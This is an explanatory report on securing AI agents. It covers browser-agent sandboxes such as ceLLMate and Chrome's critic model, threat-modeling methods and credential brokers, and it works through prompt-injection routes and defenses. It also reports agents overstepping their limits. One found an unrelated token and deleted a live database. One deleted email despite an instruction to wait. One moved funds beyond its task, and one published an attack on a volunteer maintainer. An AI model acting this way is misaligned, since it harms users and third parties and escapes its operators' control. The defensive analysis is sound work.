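ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, does run in the user's browser. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, start from the problem that an agent's basic actions don't have fixed meanings. A click at a given point on the screen might open an email or delete it, so a rule about clicks is nearly useless. Blocking an address in the agent's navigation tool doesn't work well either. When the researchers did this, the agent found the website through a search engine and clicked on the result.

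ceLLMate checks the requests the browser sends to a website rather than the agent's clicks. The browser has to send a request to change anything in an account, and these requests have stable meanings. For example, one kind of request to GitLab, a code-hosting service similar to GitHub, always adds a new access key to the user's account, regardless of which button the agent clicked.

Meng and colleagues' system needs a list, which they call an agent sitemap, that translates requests into plain actions such as "view cart" or "place order". They expect each website to publish its own. The website or another trusted party also writes policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition, such as a maximum price. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the smallest set of policies the agent needs to complete it. The model receives only the task and the policies,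 so text on a web page can't influence its choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then blocks whatever the selected policies don't allow.

The researchers tested ceLLMate on GitLab with two tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. They wrote 12 scripts that behaved like an agent under an attacker's full control, so the test didn't depend on a model falling for an injection. The scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and give an attacker access, among other things, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7 to 15 percent longer to load with ceLLMate running. In a separate test, three models chose the correct policies for at least 94 percent of tasks in every category.

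All 12 attacks required an action that the policies didn't allow, but ceLLMate can't stop an attacker from misusing an allowed action. For example, if the freelancer's agent may comment on issues, ceLLMate doesn't check whether a comment contains a client's private code. Unlike SOPGuard, it also doesn't track where information came from, so the two would cover some of each other's gaps.

ceLLMate also depends on websites, though less than Hossen's check does. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions, and a trusted outsider could do the same for other services. The sitemap needs updating whenever the website changes, and a missing entry can leave an action unprotected. ceLLMate doesn't cover WebSockets, a kind of continuous connection that many websites use for live updates. It also assumes that no malicious extension interferes with the browser's requests,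 and the attack on Claude for Chrome suggests that this assumption is not always safe.

### What browser makers offer

The simplest protection is to give the agent a separate browser in which the user isn't signed in to anything. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term fix, because an agent without the user's cookies can't read their mail or act in their accounts. Comet could have summarized the Reddit post this way. But the agent then can't do anything that requires an account unless the user signs in again there. Chaikin and Sahib also want browsers to keep agent sessions separate from ordinary browsing, and *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* reports that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

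Google lets its Chrome agent, auto browse, work in the user's signed-in browser but limits what the agent can do there. Google launched it in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the protections.

Chrome limits the agent to websites related to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and a shorter list of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that sees no web content chooses the sites. The first version had only the shorter list. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which blocks a route that ShadowLeak used.

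A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It gets a short description of the action but not the text of the page, so planted instructions can't reach it directly. In Hossen's first scenario, the request was for a summary, and a note made it seem necessary to approve an application's access. The critic would have to judge whether the approval served the request without reading the note. It would probably refuse, but as a model it can make mistakes. Parker doesn't give figures for how often the critic or the other layers stop an attack.

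Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive websites, such as banks, and before it signs in anywhere with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, messages and other important actions. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, the agent can sign in through Google's password manager without exposing the password to the model. This protects the password but not the account, because the agent can use the account after signing in.

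In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same main protections: limits on websites, the critic, and stops before high-stakes steps. Chrome's history now also marks pages the agent opened in the background, which would help a user work out afterward what the agent did.

The table below applies four of these defenses to three of the attacks. The results follow from the published designs, not from tests, and assume that each website supports the defense.

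| Attack | Separate signed-out browser | Limits on websites | ceLLMate | Authority envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a code in Gmail and posts it on Reddit | Stops it | Stop it if Gmail isn't on the list | Stops it if the policies leave out Gmail | Doesn't apply |
| Agent approves a stranger's application | Stops it | Stop it if the consent page's website isn't on the list | Stops it unless the policies allow approvals | Stops it |
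| Agent copies a private address into a public profile on the same website | Stops it but also blocks tasks that need the account | Don't stop it | Stops it unless the policies allow profile edits | Doesn't apply |

The freelancer's usual task is harder to protect than any of these. To fix a bug that a client describes by email, the agent needs to read the mailbox and write to GitHub, so a signed-out browser won't work and a list of allowed websites has to include both. Instructions planted in the client's email could lead the agent to open another client's message and paste it into a public comment. ceLLMate would allow this if the task included commenting. SOPGuard would prompt the freelancer for approval before the agent pasted the message, but it would show the same prompt for the bug description, so the freelancer would have to read the comment to know which one was being pasted.

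## Can isolation prevent harm to money, records and reputation?

Hiding files or closing the routes out of a sandbox can prevent theft. But an agent can also misuse a permission, for example by deleting a client's records or sending the client an insulting email. Such misuse doesn't require private data to leave the sandbox, and the harmful request can look just like the agent's normal requests.

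Agents can cause harm without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reviewed 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and verified 344 that were relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system did damage without anyone attacking it. The most common real-world damage was deleted data and code, with 65 cases in the article's text and 69 in its chart. The researchers found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise afterward, which they attribute to people letting agents do more unattended. More people using agents could also explain the rise. Both researchers work for Cyera, a security company. The figures don't show how often agents cause damage, because people are more likely to report dramatic failures than small ones.

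### Deleted records

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is an account by PocketOS's founder, Crane. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's account of its own actions may be inaccurate.

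Nobody had given the agent a credential for this, but it looked for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing it could also delete data.

A sandbox could have prevented the deletion by hiding that file or blocking Railway's address. It can do neither when the agent's job is to manage servers at Railway, because the agent needs a token and the address. A request to delete the live database goes to the same address as a request to delete an old test copy, and only Railway can reliably tell them apart.

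Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular tasks or projects. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one project but the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Both agree that the token in this case could do far more than its purpose required.

The loss looked permanent at first because the newest backup Crane could use was three months old, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. Crane spent Saturday helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect cars. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but too late to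 prevent Saturday's disruption.

The deletion took effect immediately because the agent used Railway's programming interface. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, the company would have waited 48 hours before erasing the data. Railway has since extended the wait to the programming interface. An undo period protects records only if it covers every way an agent could delete them.

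PocketOS was also lucky. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume in the same way 11 days earlier. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The new undo period may not always work. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another customer reports that they reattached a volume before its final deletion date but still couldn't open the data.

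Agents can delete email too. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, had tried an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but to do nothing until she said so. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes only an attempted deletion. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

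The agent had permission to delete mail, and Yue's instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow. A connector that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have helped, whereas a sandbox that let it reach the mailbox would not. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes the agent's apology and its promise that this wouldn't happen again, but neither limits what the agent can do.

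A sandbox can do more when the records are files in a folder on the user's computer. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. Claude Cowork's setting that blocks deletion in a shared folder could prevent such a loss, but an agent with write access may still be able to overwrite the files.

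Some deletions are much harder to recover from. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server and destroyed months of work, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* in Tom's Hardware. A sandbox on an employee's laptop wouldn't have protected that server if the agent's work required access to it.

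### Money

Agents have cost their users money in fewer documented cases. Halamish and Tokarev count 19 in their text and 10 in their chart, including runaway bills and trading agents that lost capital. In another case they describe, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent wrote and ran code that also moved about 1,446 USDT, nearly the whole available balance, from the user's ordinary wallet to a wallet for futures trading. USDT is a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar per unit. The money still belonged to the user, but losses on futures trades could now use it up.

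The agent needed access to the exchange to close the position, so any sandbox that allowed the task would probably have allowed the transfer too. A spending limit might not have blocked the transfer either, because the money moved between two of the user's own wallets.

Spending limits work better against runaway bills than against single mistaken payments. An agent stuck in a loop can keep buying computing time all night, and a spending cap at the provider stops the purchases whatever caused the loop. Halamish and Tokarev say that budgets and limits on request rates can turn a $47,000 incident into a $200 one. That is plausible for a bill that grows over time, but a daily cap of $200 wouldn't stop a single mistaken payment of $150.

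### Other people's accounts

An agent can harm people who aren't using it. In spring 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta, Instagram's owner, ran for people locked out of their accounts. The assistant could trigger an email containing a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system failed to check whether the email address someone gave was the one on the account. So a stranger could receive the link and choose a new password.

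Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hacked accounts of the Obama White House and the Space Force's chief master sergeant briefly displayed pro-Iranian images and messages. The hackers also claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars at resale.

The takeovers started before the news broke in June. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list April 17 as the date of the breach, May 31 as the date Meta discovered it, and 20,225 people affected. SecurityWeek notes that the true number may be lower because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure, but the Maine number comes from Meta's own filing.

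Meta says the assistant "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher who spoke to Krebs on Security, says attackers can trick chatbots just as they trick human support staff. Making the model harder to trick wouldn't have replaced the missing check. Someone who has lost access to an old email address may make the same request as a thief, and the conversation may not reveal the difference. The assistant was a confused deputy, because it could start a password reset for any account and did so for people who had no right to a reset.

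A stricter sandbox around the assistant would not have stopped the attack, because sending reset links was part of the assistant's job. A sandbox on the victims' computers would not have helped either, since the attackers never needed to touch them. Two-factor login kept the attackers out of accounts that used it. Meta disabled the tool, canceled the outstanding links and required the affected users to verify their identity and reset their passwords. These steps could return accounts to their owners but couldn't undo the exposure of any private messages the attackers had read, and Meta doesn't know what they saw.

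### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small code change. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (summarized in Willison, 2026).

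In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and described a sandboxed OpenClaw agent, running in a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator meant this setup to keep their personal data from leaking, and there is no sign that it failed. But the operator had also told the agent to blog frequently and to answer comments without asking. The operator says they neither ordered the post attacking Shambaugh nor read it before the agent published it.

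The agent used GitHub for its blog as well as its code. Blocking GitHub would have stopped the attack, but also the code contributions the operator had set up the agent to make.

Shambaugh can't verify the operator's story. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He found that the account was active for 59 hours without a long break and published the post eight hours in, which suggests that software was doing the work but doesn't rule out a message from the operator. The sandbox would have been no more useful if the operator had directed the post, because the agent would have published it through the same account.

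A second agent wrote several blog posts complaining about Wikipedia's volunteer editors after they banned it, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

### Why reputation is hard to protect

A sandbox rule can restrict access to a specific folder, and a connector's permissions can restrict access to a specific mailbox. Reputation consists of what other people believe about someone, so it has no location to restrict. A rule can control which accounts an agent may post from, but whether a post does harm depends on its content, who reads it and whether they believe it.

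The harm can also continue after the author apologizes, because many people who read an accusation will never see the correction. MJ Rathbun published an apology, but the original attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post instead of to his account or the full discussion. He points out that checking every claim takes far more work than most readers can do.

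Coverage of the attack then created another false record when the news site Ars Technica published quotes that Shambaugh had never written. Ars Technica later took the article down and admitted that AI had invented the quotes. Some people wrongly took the retraction to mean that the whole story was false.

Shambaugh considers the retraction an example of reputation working as it should. The reporter apologized, and readers knew whom to hold responsible. That pressure is absent when an agent's operator can't be traced. The freelancer's agent, however, writes to clients from the freelancer's own address, so clients would know whom to blame. This gives the freelancer a good reason to supervise the agent, but any insulting email also damages the freelancer's reputation.

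A quick response can limit the damage. Shambaugh spent hours writing a rebuttal on the day of the attack, and he says it has worked "for now". But he already knew how these agents behave and had time to respond. Someone who found the post a month later, perhaps after losing a job offer, would find the damage much harder to limit.

### Drafts, delays, limits and separate accounts

Users and services can prevent or reduce many of these harms by controlling the action itself. The table shows how five measures would apply to the cases, based on the published accounts rather than on tests.

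| Measure | PocketOS database | Yue's email | Wallet transfer | Post about Shambaugh | Instagram accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter sandbox | Could hide the token or block Railway | Wouldn't help if the mailbox stayed connected | Wouldn't help if the exchange stayed reachable | Would have to block GitHub | Wouldn't help |
| Draft or approval | Would help if a person noticed the mistake | Would help | Would help if the request showed the transfer | Would help if the operator read the post | Would help only if staff checked who owned the account |
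| Undo period | Would help | Would help if Yue noticed in time | Could return the money if it was still there | Could remove the post but not what people had read | Could return the account but not undo disclosure |
| Limit on amounts or number of actions | Wouldn't stop a single deletion | Could stop it after a few emails | Would help if it covered transfers between wallets | Wouldn't stop a single post | Could reduce the number of takeovers |
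| Separate account for the agent | Would help if it couldn't reach live data | Wouldn't help, because the task needed her inbox | Would limit the loss to that account's balance | Protected the operator but not Shambaugh | Doesn't apply |

An undo period works as long as the service keeps the old version and nobody has acted on the change. It suits deletion well, because Railway can keep a deleted volume for two days at little cost to the customer. Abdelwahab says to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". For emails and public posts, the delay has to come before anyone else can read them. If the freelancer's agent can save drafts but not send them, an insulting email stays in the drafts folder, where the freelancer can delete it.

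Delays help only if someone checks during them. MJ Rathbun's operator kept the agent running for six days after it published the attack, so a 48-hour delay might have passed without anyone reading the post. Drafts likewise help only if the user reads them before approving them. Drafts also slow the work down, and a freelancer who has to review every routine reply may decide the agent isn't worth using.

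Separate accounts limit what an agent can damage, but they can also leave the people it harms without a remedy. MJ Rathbun's accounts didn't name the operator, so Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction. If the freelancer gives the agent its own GitHub account, the profile can name the freelancer as its owner and give a contact address for anyone the agent harms. The agent would still have access only to the projects the freelancer chose.

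## What changes when a threat model starts from the user's assets?

The starting point of a threat model affects which defenses an engineer considers. With an undo period at Railway, PocketOS would not have lost its Saturday, and a mail connector without permission to delete would have protected Yue's inbox. Neither measure is part of a sandbox, and an engineer who asks only how a program might escape its container has little reason to think of them.

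### Three places to start

Adam Shostack describes three ways to model threats in his textbook chapter *Strategies for Threat Modeling*: focusing on software, attackers or assets. He recommends focusing on software as usually the most appropriate.

A software-centered model begins with a diagram of the system. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* tells engineers to look at each process, data store, data flow, outside party and trust boundary, then choose controls. OpenClaw's volunteers began in much the same way. The scope section of their *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is a table of components, including the agent's runtime, the gateway that routes its messages, the links to chat services and the marketplace for skills. A similar diagram for the freelancer would show the harness, the sandbox, the proxy and the connectors, with the mail provider as a box at the edge.

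An attacker-centered model begins with who might attack and how. MITRE (2026) matched reported OpenClaw incidents to methods in ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems, and then looked for ways to counter them. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes three attackers: one who controls content the agent reads, one who distributes tampered plugins, and a malicious customer on a shared system. Its threat model doesn't list assets. The paper first mentions the user's credentials and session tokens as assets to protect in a later section on the goals of defenses.

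Lists of attackers can have large gaps. For the textbook, Shostack cataloged every serious grouping of attackers he could find. In *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he writes that he later realized they all left out children, who are good at getting around Apple's screen time limits, as well as relatives and former partners.

Microsoft's *Security Briefs* compares starting from assets to thinking about what you want to protect in your house. You list the valuables, then consider how someone might get at each one. The article defines a digital asset as something an attacker wants to read, tamper with or stop you from using. It warns against counting every part of the system diagram, such as the web server, as an asset.

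### The steps of an asset-centered model

The US standards agency NIST has a method for this, in a draft by Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*. NIST never finalized the draft, though it said in January 2025 that it planned to. The method examines attacks on selected data and the defenses against them, so that an organization doesn't have to rely only on general advice about good practice. Aouad (2023), in *NIST's Threat Modeling Recommendation and Methodology*, breaks it into four steps:

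1. Describe the system and the data. For each kind of data, record where it may be, how it moves, who or what can access it, and whether the aim is to keep it secret, unaltered or available.
2. Choose the attack vectors to include, meaning the ways an attacker could reach the data in each location.
3. Describe the controls that would counter each attack vector.
4. Analyze the whole model, weighing how much each control reduces the risk against its cost and its effect on how well the system works.

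Suppose the freelancer applies this to client correspondence. The first step turns up locations beyond the mailbox, because the harness copies each message the agent reads into the model's input, and further copies may end up in logs or the agent's memory. The people and programs with access include the freelancer, the mail provider and every application that holds an OAuth grant.

In the second step, the freelancer considers each location. An attacker could reach the mailbox through prompt injection, a stolen token or consent phishing. Once a message is in the model's input, planted text could lead the agent to repeat the message in a public GitHub comment.

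Possible controls include a connector that can only save drafts and a separate agent session for each client. A sandbox would be an obvious control if the asset were the cloud key, but it does little to protect the correspondence. In the last step, the freelancer decides whether the controls are worth the trouble. With the drafts-only connector, the freelancer has to review every reply, and separate sessions make it harder to reuse work between clients.

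The method is about data, so it doesn't cover everything a user might lose. Aouad notes that the failure of a system that doesn't hold the data in question would be out of scope. An insulting email could hurt the freelancer's reputation without revealing a secret or altering an existing record. To cover money and reputation, the freelancer also has to write down which actions are acceptable.

That is harder than listing locations, because the same action can be right or wrong. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of deleting a file, which could be routine cleanup or sabotage. They consider an action secure only if it meets four conditions:

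- The agent is pursuing an objective the user authorized.
- The action serves that objective.
- The instruction came from an authenticated source.
- The flow of information respects everyone's permissions.

Checking these conditions would require knowing which piece of text caused the agent to act. Nobody can read that directly from a model, so Siu and colleagues treat it as an ideal for real defenses to approximate. The freelancer can turn some of the conditions into simpler rules. Software can check that a reply goes only to the client who sent the message, but it can't reliably tell whether the reply contains another client's plans.

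### Shostack's objection to asset lists

Shostack (2014) thinks discussing assets usually doesn't improve a threat model. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, he quotes his textbook: "There's no direct line from assets to threats." Someone who has listed the assets still needs a method for finding threats. At best, the list suggests things to look for in a model of the software, so he would build that model first. He accepts that assets help rank threats afterward.

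His main example is a retail bank. The bank's most obvious asset is money, which actually moves between accounts in only one system, the general ledger. Nearly everything the bank runs can reach the ledger, except the computers employees use for their daily work. Even the programs that calculate taxes can often move money, not just read the ledger. An analyst who lists every route to the ledger therefore ends up with essentially a map of the bank's software. This costs more than mapping the software directly, because the analyst needs extra people to explain the business processes.

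Shostack also finds the word "asset" vague. In *Assets, Again*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he separates three meanings: things you want to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to something else. The difference can matter a great deal, because defenders may overlook what attackers want. After Russian hackers broke into US government networks through SolarWinds software, a news report speculated that they had taken nuclear secrets or vaccine data. In *The Asset Trap*, Shostack bet that the top prize was the keys that mail servers use to sign outgoing email. With those, the hackers could forge messages from officials that would pass any check. He was fairly sure that his readers hadn't put those keys on their lists of assets.

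Shostack admits he doesn't know whether he or the reporter was right. This uncertainty is part of his case against asset lists, which he thinks encourage people to base defenses on stories about what an attacker wants. He would rather they defend the system they are working on, because they understand it.

### Why the list helps an agent's user

The security consultant Gunnar Peterson, reviewing the textbook, replied that starting from software suits a software company but works less well for a bank or healthcare company. People there find it easier to start with accounts and confidential data, and to see what a threat would mean for the business. Shostack answered that "it depends who you are", and that people who know the software should start with it. He returned to the question in Shostack (2025), *Who Are "We"?*, which compares techniques for a system's creators with techniques for people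 who did not help create it, such as consumers comparing products.

The freelancer is one of those consumers. They didn't write the harness and can't inspect the mail provider's systems, but they know which mailbox receives their password resets and which clients would leave after a leak. Shostack wants builders to start from software because they know it best, and by the same reasoning the freelancer should start from assets.

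His objection is stronger for the company that builds the agent, since its engineers do know the software. But a complete map of the bank's software includes the money, because the bank runs both the ledger and the systems around it. An agent company's diagram may stop at the connector, showing the user's mailbox and cloud account only as a box labeled "external service". An engineer who traces the cloud key has to look inside that box, where a password reset links the mailbox to the cloud account.

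The file theft from Claude Cowork shows how starting from the user's assets could help a builder. If Anthropic's engineers had begun with the user's documents and asked who could end up with them, they might have noticed sooner that an approved address led to every customer's account.

Shostack is right that a list of assets doesn't produce defenses by itself. The entry "reputation" doesn't help until the freelancer names the ways the agent could damage it, such as emailing clients or commenting publicly under the freelancer's name. Someone then has to find the connector and the permission that make each one possible, which still requires studying the software.

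### What published threat models protect

Many published threat models for agents list assets, but these often belong to the agent system. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer that checks an OpenClaw agent's incoming text, tool calls and outgoing messages. The paper lists five kinds of protected asset: the hidden instructions that shape the agent's behavior, permission to use tools, local configuration, secrets such as keys and tokens, and the audit records and security policies that operators rely on.

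Of these, only the secrets clearly belong to the user. Tool privileges overlap with the user's interests, because they include actions that have effects outside the conversation. But if the agent insulted a client, the harm would count only as misuse of a tool. PRISM checks outgoing messages for secrets and signs of an attack, so a message that was merely rude might pass both checks. Li doesn't present PRISM as a complete sandbox or as a solution to every agent security problem.

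A threat model can start from assets and still leave out nearly everything the user owns. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue for an asset-centered approach and identify eight types of asset: a model's inputs, its outputs, explanations of those outputs, datasets, the model's parameters, the criteria for testing it, the results of those tests, and the settings used to design and train it. Their method helps developers trace how a flaw anywhere in a complicated system could affect the AI. A client's email would count as an input, but the freelancer's bank balance would not fit any of the eight types.

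*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware that protects data while a program is using it, has a similar focus. The assets it covers include the user's prompts and documents, but also model weights, system prompts and messages between agents.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) comes closer to the user's view. It describes software that decides whether to allow, refuse or ask about each action an agent proposes. The paper lists six assets: files, secrets, memory and session state, external services, the accuracy of tool results, and audit logs. The first four would matter to almost any user, but "external services" groups the mailbox, the bank and GitHub together, although they differ in the harm involved and the chance of undoing it. A separate table of threats partly makes up for this by including actions that irreversibly delete, send or publish something.

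*Bounded Agents* (2026), a threat model for companies, explicitly covers harmful transfers, deletions and account changes. It also lists email, but as a channel through which company data could leak. This could mislead a designer working for the freelancer, whose mailbox is itself an asset. A designer who sees email only as a leak risk will inspect outgoing messages but may let the agent read every incoming password reset.

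*MATRA* (2026) lists assets that most users would recognize. It examines an OpenClaw agent that works for a developer and has access to a company's customer database. The seven assets include the developer's messaging accounts, files and credentials, as well as the company's customers. The customers are included because an attacker who controls the agent could message them as the developer and trick them into giving up their passwords.

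MATRA's assets came from a diagram of how data moves through the system, so Shostack could fairly cite it as support. Such a diagram can show what users stand to lose if it includes the accounts and people that the connectors reach. MATRA also shows the limits of rating each asset's risk in words. It rated eight of the nine harmful outcomes "High", which is a good reason to worry about the setup but gives little help in deciding what to fix first.

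*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on AI assistants, begins by defining the user as someone with a Gmail account and a Google calendar. The assets are the user's personal data, the applications the assistant controls, devices (including home equipment such as an internet-connected window), and the user's mood, which few security papers treat as an asset.

| Threat model | Assets that belong to the user or people they deal with | Assets that belong to the agent system |
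|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw PRISM | Secrets; tool privileges in part | Hidden instructions, configuration, audit records and policies |
| Threat Modeling for AI | Some inputs and outputs | Datasets, model parameters, tests and settings |
| When Agents Handle Secrets | Prompts, documents and service credentials | Model weights, system prompts, runtime state, messages between agents |
| Agentao | Files, secrets, memory, external services | Accuracy of tool results, audit logs |
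| Bounded Agents | Company data, cloud resources, money and accounts | Tool access, audit trail |
| MATRA | Credentials, messaging accounts, files, memory, database, customers | The agent application |
| Invitation Is All You Need! | Personal data, applications, mood, devices | None |

Sorting the assets into these columns takes some judgment, and seven threat models can't represent the whole field. None of the seven lists reputation as an asset, but *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), a threat model for the work of people who supervise AI systems, gives an organization's reputation as an example of an abstract asset.

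The lists probably look like this because researchers tend to name what their own system can defend. That is reasonable for testing the system, but a product described as protecting "critical assets" may not protect the user's mailbox.

### A worked example

Putting rough values on the assets can help the freelancer decide which to protect first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laptop incident would cost the freelancer $500, a stolen cloud key $5,000, a misused mailbox $8,000 and a damaged reputation $3,000. If each happened once, the total loss would be $16,500.

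The freelancer is considering two kinds of protection. The first is a machine sandbox that prevents 95 percent of the harm to the laptop and 80 percent of the harm from a stolen key. The second is a set of account controls, such as letting the agent save emails but not send them, which prevents 70 percent of the harm to the mailbox and 80 percent of the harm to reputation. For each asset, the remaining loss is:

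value × (1 − share of harm prevented)

With the sandbox, for example, the remaining loss for the key is $5,000 × (1 − 0.8) = $1,000. Adding the remaining losses for all four assets gives the total for each choice.

| Asset | No protection | Sandbox | Account controls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $25 | $500 | $25 |
| Cloud key | $5,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Mailbox | $8,000 | $8,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
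| Reputation | $3,000 | $3,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Total | $16,500 | $12,025 | $8,500 | $4,025 |

The sandbox cuts the total by 27 percent, and the account controls cut it by 48 percent. The sandbox protects the laptop and the key very well, but those two assets make up only a third of what the freelancer could lose. A product test that measured only harm to those two assets would give the sandbox a score of over 80 percent and the account controls zero.

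The result depends heavily on the value of the key. If the key controls servers for all the freelancer's clients, losing it might cost $50,000. The sandbox then cuts the total loss by 66 percent, while the account controls cut it by only 13 percent, which reverses their ranking. With the other numbers unchanged, the two reduce the loss equally when the key is worth about $9,400, so the freelancer needs only a rough idea of whether the key is worth more or less than that.

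The 80 percent figure assumes that the sandbox's settings hide the key or block every route out. Several coding agents have loose default rules for reading, so a script might read the key and upload it to an allowed address. The sandbox would then prevent none of the loss from the stolen key and would save the freelancer only $475, or 3 percent of the original total.

### What the sum leaves out

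The example treats all four incidents as equally likely, whereas *Invitation Is All You Need!* scores each risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. With equal likelihoods, the sandbox saves $4,475 and the account controls save $8,000. The sandbox would save more if incidents involving the laptop and key were more than about 1.8 times as likely as those involving the mailbox and reputation. The freelancer has little evidence about that ratio, because neither injection tests nor crime statistics measure it.

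The sum also treats the assets as separate, although access to one can give an attacker access to another. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues include such links in their method. In the AI systems they study, an attacker who controls one asset typically gains weaker control over the assets that depend on it. For example, someone who can change the training data can influence the model but not set its parameters directly. Control of a mailbox can be worse, because the attacker may be able to use it to reset the cloud account's password and take full control of the account.

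This can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the key is worth $50,000 and anyone who misuses the mailbox can also take over the cloud account by resetting its password. A mailbox incident could then cost $58,000. If the account controls still prevent 70 percent of that, they save $43,000 in total, $40,600 on the mailbox and $2,400 on reputation. The sandbox saves $40,475, because it protects the copy of the key on the laptop but doesn't prevent the password reset. The account controls therefore save slightly more, even at the high key value that had favored the sandbox.

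*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyzes an AI assistant for healthcare, starting from three harms: interference with medical procedures, leaked patient records and loss of access to the service. Each harm is the root of an attack-defense tree, a diagram whose branches show the steps an attacker would have to take to cause it. Some branches are alternatives, some require several steps together, and some require steps in a particular order. The researchers scored how easy each step would be, attached possible defenses to the steps and compared combinations of defenses by cost.

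They found that many threats passed through a few shared points, where one defense could weaken several attacks. For the freelancer, the root of one tree might be "a stranger runs up my cloud bill". One branch goes through the key file on the laptop and another through a password reset. The sandbox blocks the first, and a second proof of identity may block the other. A spending cap at the cloud provider limits the damage from both. The freelancer might not think of the cap when choosing between a sandbox and account controls, because it is part of neither.

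A tree also takes more work than a sum and still relies on guesses. Nagaraja and Bahsi based their scores on known software flaws where they could, but had to make assumptions about attacks specific to language models.

The sum also includes only the freelancer's losses. If a client pays a false invoice sent from the freelancer's mailbox, the table includes the freelancer's lost business and damaged reputation but not the client's payment. A client drawing up the same table would probably put the freelancer's mailbox at the top.

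## How can an agent use a credential without holding it?

A sandbox can protect the freelancer's cloud key by hiding it, but then the agent can't use the key to start a server for a client. If the freelancer puts the key inside the sandbox, any hostile script that runs there can copy it.

To protect credentials, engineers try to let the agent use a key without being able to copy it. They can keep the key in a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds the key to approved requests. They can also issue credentials that don't work if copied to another machine.

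### One request through a broker

Suppose the agent has fixed a client's bug and needs to open a pull request on GitHub. The GitHub token is in the laptop's password store, outside the sandbox. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the documentation for one broker, describes roughly these steps:

1. A program in the sandbox sends the request without the token, and the sandbox's network settings direct it to the broker.
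2. The broker checks the destination against its rules, which also determine which credential to use there.
3. The broker decrypts the request. A stricter broker now checks the action too, such as whether the request opens a pull request or deletes a project.
4. The broker adds the token to a header, a labeled field at the start of the request. It then opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub and forwards the request.
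5. GitHub replies, and the broker passes the reply back to the program.

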